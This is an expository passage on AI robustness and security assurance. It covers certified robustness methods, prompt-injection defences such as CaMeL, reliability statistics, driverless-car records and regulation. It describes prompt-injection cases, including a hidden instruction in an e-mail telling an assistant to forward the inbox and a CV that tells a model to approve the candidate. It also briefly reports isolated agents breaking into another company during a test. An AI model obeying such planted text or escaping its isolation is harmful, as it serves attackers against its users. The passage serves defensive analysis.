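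Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer the organisers scored as incorrect, including the overall winner, which gave one. Part of the difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to a boundary can get a different label on a different machine. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to supply a proof that others can check.

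### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Another approach is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if a change of size r in its input changes its output by at most L × r. If this holds for every score, and the highest score leads the second highest by m, no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the label. With L = 1 and m = 0.4, the label is safe against every change smaller than 0.2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, points out that anyone who knows L can therefore certify an input by running the network once.

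A useful value of L is hard to get. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers is easy, but the result is usually so large that only tiny changes can be certified. Researchers therefore design each layer to keep the total constant at 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this method to networks with 1 to 2 billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Language models pose a further problem, because standard attention layers have no such constant.

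### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no information about a network's weights. The operator adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and gives the picture whichever label comes up most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated exactly how large a change to the picture this procedure is sure to withstand.

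Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the picture, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common label. The procedure gives the same label for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. If the copies get only two different labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

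Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the label "cat". On the standard bell curve, 99% of values fall below 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. No change smaller than that can replace "cat" as the most common label.

The proof is based on the worst network that would still label 99% of the noisy copies "cat", which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of 0.5 could lower this network's share of "cat" answers from 99% to 91%, a change of 1 could lower it to 63%, and a change of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, where the label can flip. Every other network that labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about how the network works inside.

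Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one number in a picture from black to full brightness, or 100 numbers by a tenth of the range each. Spread over all 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet picture, a change of 1.16 alters each by 0.003, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. A network must therefore tolerate a lot of random noise to get a small guarantee against chosen changes, which reflects the gap between random and chosen changes described in the first section.

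Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. More noise gives larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. In their experiments, accuracy without an attack was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

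A fast version of the procedure, which uses fewer copies, declines to answer when the vote is too close. An attacker can still make a change within the guaranteed radius that brings the vote close to a tie, so that the system often gives no answer. In Biggio and Roli's terms, this violates availability but not integrity.

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks have the best certified results for changes measured by straight-line length, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). On handwritten digits, an easier case than photographs, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method.

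*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain on CIFAR-10, from 69.8% to 86.1%, for changes whose sizes add up to at most 0.5. Its method also makes certification almost ten times faster by tracing the noise through a linear approximation of the network. Networks are only approximately linear near an input, so these certificates may not be as strict as those of Cohen and colleagues.

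### The specification problem

All these proofs need a specification, an exact statement of what the network must do. For a picture x and a permitted change of size r, the statement is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r$$

Every symbol in the formal definition of local robustness has a precise meaning, so a program can check whether a model satisfies it. But the definition is a poor substitute for what operators want, because it does not guarantee that the original label was right and it covers only images close to one picture.

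Some more realistic requirements can also be written down. One of the competition's problems is to show that a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the right direction when sensor readings change. Another is to check whether a network's plan for an electricity grid stays close enough to the limits on the power lines. These requirements concern physical quantities, which engineers already describe with equations.

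Even then, the range of inputs can be too small to matter in practice. In one set of problems, a camera moves slightly while a network recognises objects in a room. The best programs proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

A specification can also be wrong, even when the mathematics used to check it is sound. Katz and colleagues tested the property that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

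When nobody can write an equation for a requirement, researchers sometimes use a second learned model to define it. In one set of competition problems, an image-generating network defines what counts as a sheared digit, and the proof shows that a classifier recognises every digit this network can produce within certain limits. The guarantee depends on whether the network produces all the sheared digits that occur in practice.

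Language makes the problem harder. The competition's safeNLP problems concern small classifiers that recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in various ways without changing its meaning, converted the new versions too, and drew the smallest box containing all the results. The task was to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The best programs proved this for 418 boxes and found wrongly labelled points in the other 662.

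The programs settled every question about the boxes, but this did not settle the designers' questions about sentences. A violation need not correspond to any real sentence, because most points in a box may not come from converting one. A proof also does not cover a new wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

Verification of complete language models has barely begun. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests of a verification method on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The method certified in 40% of cases that the model's next token would stay the same if the numbers representing its input changed by up to 0.002. An attacker who replaces even one word changes those numbers by far more. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor, and sampling found no wrong certificates when this factor was 2. With a factor of 1.5, the method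 certified 54% of cases, but some of the certificates were wrong.

Proving that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer would take more than a faster verifier. Somebody would first have to define "harmful" so exactly that a program could decide it for every possible text. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they already know. For example, dosage information that a nurse needs may be dangerous to give to someone else. If an operator used a trained harm classifier as the definition, the proof would show only that one network never produces text that another network labels harmful, and the second network may have adversarial examples of its own.

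### Why a prompt cannot separate instructions from data

For language models, the alternative is to limit the effects of the model's outputs without proving anything about the outputs themselves. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that security professionals often misunderstand prompt injection because they compare it with SQL injection, an older attack that has a complete solution.

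SQL injection works when a program pastes a visitor's text from a web form into a database command. To prevent this, the program can use a parameterised query, which is a command with a gap in it, and send the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database handles commands and values differently, so it never treats the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it handles all tokens alike, whether they came from the operator, the user or a stranger's web page. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to assess a candidate's CV, and hidden text in the CV tells it to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to prioritize its instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks. According to David C, these methods try to impose a distinction that the technology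 does not make.

StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, shows the difference. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ as sending instructions and data through separate channels, much like a parameterised query. But StruQ relies on a specially trained model to follow only the instruction channel, and that model has learned a tendency rather than the fixed rule a database follows.

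David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C thinks they cannot fully repair a language model. They should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and restrict the tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

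He also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger send messages from an employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's e-mail should not be able to send them either.

This argument explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent, but it doesn't prove that prevention is impossible. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever solve it the way parameterised queries solved SQL injection. Training has also made attacks less likely to succeed, as the newer models' results show. But a lower success rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail, whereas parameterised queries guarantee that the database never executes a value.

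### CaMeL on one e-mail task

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH published one of the first major papers on such restrictions. David C recommends the paper, which presents a system called CaMeL. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CaMeL as a combination of a language model that plans, a second language model that reads, and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan step by step.

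Suppose a user writes, "Find the date of the site visit in Anna's latest e-mail and send it to Ben." A stranger has got into Anna's account and added an instruction to her e-mail for AI assistants to forward the whole inbox to another address. A system of this design would handle the request as follows.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch Anna's latest e-mail, extract a date from it, and send the date to Ben. It has not seen the e-mail, so the stranger's sentence cannot influence the plan.
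2. The interpreter fetches the e-mail and records that its text comes from an untrusted source.
3. The reading model receives the e-mail and extracts the date. It may well be taken in by the stranger's sentence, but it has no tools and cannot add steps to the plan. It can only return a value, and the interpreter can reject a value that is not a date.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the permissions attached to the data. Ben's name came from the user, and the date came from Anna's e-mail. If the operator's rules allow Ben to receive information from that e-mail, the interpreter sends the message. If they do not, it stops or asks the user.

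*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL as taking both its control flow (the order of the steps) and its data flow (which result goes into which step) from the trusted request. A stranger whose text the system reads can still supply a value, but cannot decide what the system does with it. This resembles a parameterised query, with the plan as the command and the stranger's text supplying only the value. The guarantee holds even if an attack fools the model that reads the text.

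### What the design costs and what it leaves open

A fixed plan rules out tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. If the user writes "do whatever Anna asks in her e-mail", the plan has to come from the e-mail, so it is no longer separate from the data the agent reads. The same problem arises when an agent has to read an error message before deciding how to repair a program.

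If every value computed from untrusted text counts as untrusted, a long task may leave the agent with almost nothing it can use without asking the user. Frequent questions are also a security problem, because people who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* mentions work on more permissive tracking, which is meant to reduce this problem.

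Several attacks remain possible even if the software works perfectly:

- The attacker can supply a false value. In the example, the stranger could change the date, and Ben would miss the visit. Likewise, somebody who plants text in an inbox could cause the reading model to leave an important e-mail out of a summary, as in the 2026 attack competition.
- The user's request may hand the attacker an important choice. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to the account named in it, whoever wrote the invoice chooses the account. Only a separate rule about payments could stop this.
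- The trusted request may be a forgery. In the attack on Claude for Chrome, another browser extension faked the user's click, so a plan based on that click would have served the attacker from the start.
- The user may be the attacker. The design protects users from other people's text, and does nothing about a jailbreak in which the user wants the forbidden answer.

Later designs differ mainly in what the conventional code checks. *Authority Is Not a String* describes several of them and adds its own, CapScope, for agents that write software.

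| Design | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Fides | Labels that record how secret and how trustworthy each piece of data is |
| AgentArmor | A record of the agent's actions, converted into a form of program and checked for violations |
| ToolGate | Formal conditions attached to each use of a tool |
| PACT | Where a value came from, if it decides something important such as who receives a payment |
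| CapScope | Permissions that the operator's policy grants before the agent reads any untrusted text |

PACT addresses the invoice problem directly because it defines an attack as untrusted text determining such a value. CapScope fixes the agent's permissions at the start of the task and checks them whenever the agent tries to use a tool, so it does not need to track data. Its designers suggest combining it with data tracking, because an agent could otherwise put a false value into a permitted action.

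The researchers checked whether an attack had worked by examining the files on the computer, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge. But earlier defences have repeatedly failed, which is a reason to wait for independent tests. An attacker cannot change a rule in conventional code by rewording a prompt, but can look for a harmful action that the rules permit or for an error in the code.

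### Bounding outputs and bounding harm

The two kinds of guarantee limit different things. A proof about a model shows that, for every permitted input, the model's output lies in the acceptable set S. A guarantee from the surrounding software makes no claim about the model's output. If g is the software that turns an output y into an action, and A is the set of actions the operator can tolerate, the guarantee is

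$$g(y) \in A \quad \text{for every output } y$$

This guarantee holds even if an attacker controls y completely. It is also easier to establish, because g is a program that people wrote and can read. Because g need not grow with the model, an operator can switch to a larger model without having to establish the guarantee again. The guarantee also covers backdoors and agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker, provided the software controls every route to the outside world. That condition can fail, as it did when supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test broke into another company.

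Which guarantee is useful depends on where the harm occurs. With ACAS Xu, wrong advice is dangerous in itself, and the networks are small enough for proofs. With an office assistant, nobody can prove much about the model, but most of the serious harm comes from sending, paying or deleting, which software can restrict. The hardest case is a chatbot that must not explain how to make a weapon. The harm is in the text, so restricting the chatbot's tools doesn't help, and nobody can yet write the specification needed for a proof about the text.

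## Test statistics and the certification of safety-critical systems

Operators who cannot prove that a system is safe can still run it for a long time and count its failures. For the most dangerous failures, they would need a longer record than anyone can collect.

### What failure-free operation proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

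$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a system's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about e⁻³, or 5%. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the upper limit at about 1%.

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The requirement is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based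 Systems*).

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one copy fail. Testing ten copies, about the most that projects could usually afford, would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years.

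Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how long a system will probably keep working. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, so establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Observers who already believed the system was reliable need less testing, but if they test for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million, nearly all their confidence has to come from that prior belief.

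### Attempts to shorten the test

Testers normally repair each fault they find, so they might try to predict a program's reliability from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the airliner requirement, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. As testing goes on, the remaining faults show up less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An attacker who finds such a fault by studying the program does not have to wait for it to appear.

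Separate teams can also write three versions of a program, which then vote on the output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Testing cannot establish independence at the required level. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if they were independent, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. Voting among neural networks has the same weakness under attack, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

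Speeding up the test works for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A flight-control computer already receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

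A developer's past successes give only limited confidence in its next system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion should use Littlewood and Strigini's formula to put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products, such as American telephone switches, become extremely reliable, but think nobody can know this until the products have been in use for a very long time. They recommend designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on ultra-reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone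 to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A tester can check that rate with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

### The record of driverless cars

Cars are easier to assess than airliners because human drivers crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

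Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate. It objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, includes a different objection, that nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that evidence.

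Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so measuring a car's injury rate takes far fewer miles than measuring its death rate. The best injury record is from Waymo, whose taxis drive without anyone at the wheel in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

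Waymo produced that study, but others have found large reductions too. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the crash reports and kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because Waymo also reports scrapes that a private driver would never mention. By this standard, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher. The overall result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles.

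Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver aids. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore does not explain most of the difference.

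Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, which has not been peer reviewed in its current form, extends the record to 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

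This is strong evidence that the cars crash less than people do in ordinary traffic in these cities, even though nobody can fully explain how their neural networks recognise their surroundings. But the comparisons exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The cars can also ask a remote worker for help in unusual situations, so the crash record reflects the whole service, including those workers.

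The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo has to decide whether each new version is safe before that version drives on public roads, and says it does not use the crash comparison for this. It relies instead on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by tests and analysis, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why the record is silent on deliberate attack

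A crash rate depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on how the car handles it. If situation s occurs r_s times per mile and the car crashes in it with probability q_s, the crash rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_s r_s\, q_s$$

A driving record estimates the total λ. That estimate predicts future crashes only if the r_s stay roughly the same, and an attacker deliberately changes them.

Suppose an arrangement of objects by the road always makes the car crash, but occurs by chance only once in a billion miles. There is a 76% chance that it would never occur in 271 million miles of driving. It would add only one crash per billion miles to the crash rate λ, which is too little to notice. Someone who discovered it could set it up every day, and it might work on a company's whole fleet because the cars run similar software. Human drivers also make mistakes that others can exploit, but they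 do not all make the same ones.

The reliability of conventional software also depends on conditions. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to its environment, and that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Bo Li of the University of Illinois made a similar point about learned models, whose developers usually assume that test data resemble training data.

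Waymo's published figures do not count attempts to deceive the cars. If such attempts were rare, the figures contain almost no information about how they would turn out, and even if they were common, the crash totals would not show what the attackers tried. Tests of published traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars provide more direct evidence, but only about the attacks tested.

### How certifiers approve conventional software

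Aviation authorities do not ask software developers to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, because nobody can measure it. The standard for airborne software has said so for decades. Littlewood and Strigini quote its 1992 draft as saying that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes nearly the same words from a later standard. The paper adds that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to show this way.

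Certifiers instead examine how developers wrote and checked the software. Under the current airborne standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the amount of checking depends on how bad a failure would be. For the most critical software it has three main elements:

- Requirements. Developers write down what the software must do, then break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from.
- Traceability. They link every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, so a reviewer can ask of any line why it is there.
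- Coverage. They measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised. Untested code means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose.

For example, a requirement might be to deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The strictest form of coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough for this requirement, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. Critics say that such testing is extremely expensive and that studies have not shown how much it helps.

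These checks do not prove that software meets the billion-hour requirement, and Littlewood and Strigini think they fall far short of it. But they give a reviewer a reason for every part of the program. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended asking developers for more direct evidence. Because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, developers should state exactly what they claim and support it. Safety cases like Waymo's follow this approach.

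### Why a trained network does not fit

Developers use machine learning for a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians" because nobody can break it down into steps detailed enough to program. The training pictures take the place of detailed requirements, but they show only examples of what the network should do.

A reviewer cannot trace a single weight to a requirement, because training adjusts all the weights together and each one may affect the answer to every input.

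Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network, but a reviewer learns little from it. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, so a single picture may exercise nearly every line of code. Testers could instead measure how many combinations of on and off neurons their tests cover, but even the small ACAS Xu networks have far too many combinations to test.

Retraining a network to fix one mistake may change its answers to unrelated inputs. This is a further problem because engineers often build trust by changing only one part of a proven design. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this approach works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways.

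Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can replace some of this evidence when a requirement concerns a few physical quantities. For networks that read camera images or text, regulators have had to look for other evidence.

### What regulators accept instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute "learning assurance". Under its 2024 guidance for systems that assist or work with people, developers define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and give evidence that the network will do as well on new data as in training. They must also identify security threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety. EASA asks for explanations that help users, but these need not describe the network's whole computation. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal rules and guidance.

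In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance. It is a plan for developing methods and sets no certification requirements. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, and favours gaining experience with less critical applications first. The agency handles hostile access to aircraft systems mainly through separate security requirements.

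SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts focus on models that do not change after training. Developers trace requirements to the data and the trained model rather than to individual weights, then test the model over its stated operating conditions. Aviation has separate standards for deliberate interference, so a developer who follows only the machine-learning process has not fully addressed attacks.

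The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Under it, developers build a safety argument from evidence about the data, the model's performance, the surrounding vehicle and monitoring in use. The specification mainly covers errors that arise without an attacker, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

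The US Food and Drug Administration judges medical devices largely by how well they perform on data from representative patients. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes to a model if it also specifies how it will test them. This addresses the retraining problem without requiring anyone to explain the new weights. Draft guidance from January 2025 lists poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause errors among the threats manufacturers should address.

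The European Union's AI Act creates the most direct legal duty to consider adversarial inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. They must also state the system's accuracy, document its design and testing, and make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The Act does not require a full account of how the model works, and it sets no numerical limit on how often attacks may succeed.

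These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force that month and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, because the EU intends to add such requirements to its separate rules for those vehicles.

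## Can security rest on reliability that nobody can explain?

Regulators already accept measured performance as evidence about some learned systems, but some security researchers argue that good performance alone can never support a claim that a model is secure. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A record of good performance is evidence about inputs that arise in the same way as those in the record.
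2. An attacker chooses inputs, and can choose ones that the record hardly covers.
3. The failure of every attack tried so far does not justify the belief that untried attacks will fail, unless there is some further reason to expect it.
4. An account of why the system works could provide that reason, but nobody has such an account for a system with unexplained reliability.
5. Therefore, the record does not support the claim that the system is secure.

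The first two premises have an exact form. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs and F the set of inputs on which the system fails. Suppose that later inputs come from another distribution D′, in which no input is more than k times as common as it was in D. Then

$$\Pr_{D'}(F) \le k\,\Pr_{D}(F)$$

For example, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If no input then becomes more than 10 times as likely (k = 10), the rate stays below about 1%. But an attacker can keep sending an input that would otherwise arise once in a trillion times. Then k is a trillion, and the bound gives no information.

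The third premise is easier to dispute, because failed attacks are some evidence of security. If a hundred skilled people fail to break a system in a month, others with the same skills and tools will probably struggle too. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories as Karl Popper saw them, which people improve by looking for counterexamples without ever reaching certainty. On this view, a long series of failed attacks counts in a system's favour. But it is mainly evidence of security against attackers like those who have already tried. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, for example, a newer attacking model broke a target that three older ones had failed to break with the same number of queries.

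The fourth premise mentions only explanations, but a proof that covers every permitted input would also be a reason to expect untried attacks to fail. An operator can also limit the harm from outside, so that less depends on whether an attack succeeds. This leaves two versions of the conclusion:

- The strong version: nobody should use a system unless someone can explain its behaviour by the computations inside it.
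- The weak version: nobody should claim that a system is secure without some ground beyond its record. The ground may be a proof, an explanation or an outside limit on harm.

The strong version does not follow from the premises alone. It also requires that only an explanation of the inner computations is sufficient, and that every use of a system depends on a claim of security.

### Where the argument comes from

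*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) applied the argument to learned models. It defines testing as trying a system under various conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions. For each, it distinguishes naturally occurring inputs from those an attacker may choose, which gives four kinds of evidence.

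| | Naturally occurring inputs | Inputs an attacker may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Accuracy on test examples | Accuracy under known attacks |
| Verification | Theorems that limit the error rate on new data | Proofs that no permitted change alters the label |

Developers have mostly relied on testing with natural inputs, but a security guarantee requires verification for inputs an attacker might choose. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about conventional programs that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Finding n inputs that cause failure shows that at least n exist, whereas security requires an upper limit on their number.

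They did not apply the point consistently. The same post introduces CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and states that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their own argument, high accuracy shows only that the defence withstands that attack. Many defences that passed such tests later failed against adaptive attacks.

Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 prediction that testing would become less informative as defences improved has held up better. At the time, models were so easy to break that simple tests exposed their flaws. A vulnerable model can now pass a standard test, as GPT-5 Mini did in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

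In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) think machine learning is repeating an early mistake of conventional software. Companies used to repair each flaw after somebody had exploited it, a habit known as "penetrate and patch", until engineers concluded that they had to design software to be secure from the start. The paper lists 78 risks in a generic learning system, and notes that operators who don't understand how a model produces its outputs may not notice when somebody tampers with them. But the remedy it proposes is to analyse the design of the whole system, which engineers can do even if nobody can explain the model inside it.

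Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure. This applies whether or not people understand the system, so an explanation is useful only if it rules out attacks that nobody has observed.

### Ciphers that nobody has proved secure

Cryptographers trust the cipher AES although nobody has proved it secure, and it protects much of the world's internet traffic. Much of their confidence comes from more than 25 years of attacks that have failed to break it in practice. If failed attacks are good evidence that a cipher is secure, they might be good evidence that a learned model is too.

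However, the claim about the cipher is much narrower. It is roughly that nobody without the key can tell the cipher's output from random bits with much less work than trying every key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

AES also has a short, public description that does not change, so every failed attack is evidence that the same cipher is secure. Its designers explained why whole families of attack should fail, which gives grounds for trusting it beyond its record of surviving attacks. Researchers can measure its safety margin by attacking weakened versions that scramble the data fewer times. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, replaces the model every few months, and nobody has exactly defined the harmful answers it must not give.

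Cryptographers can then base a larger system on a small assumption by proving that anyone who broke the system could also break the assumption, as in the signature-based backdoor described earlier. Nobody has proved anything similar about jailbreaks or prompt injections, and automated searches have often found working ones quickly.

Even in cryptography, failed attacks can make a system look more secure than it is. SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, had survived years of expert study when researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. The cryptographer Adi Shamir predicted in 2002 that "non-crypto security will remain a mess," a line quoted in Herley's 2016 talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*.

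The comparison with ciphers refutes the view that a system needs a complete proof before it can be trusted, but neither version of the conclusion depends on that view. The comparison does not undermine the weak version, because trust in AES rests on more than its record, or the strong version, because anyone can follow each step of the cipher.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors could observe that the drug helped patients.

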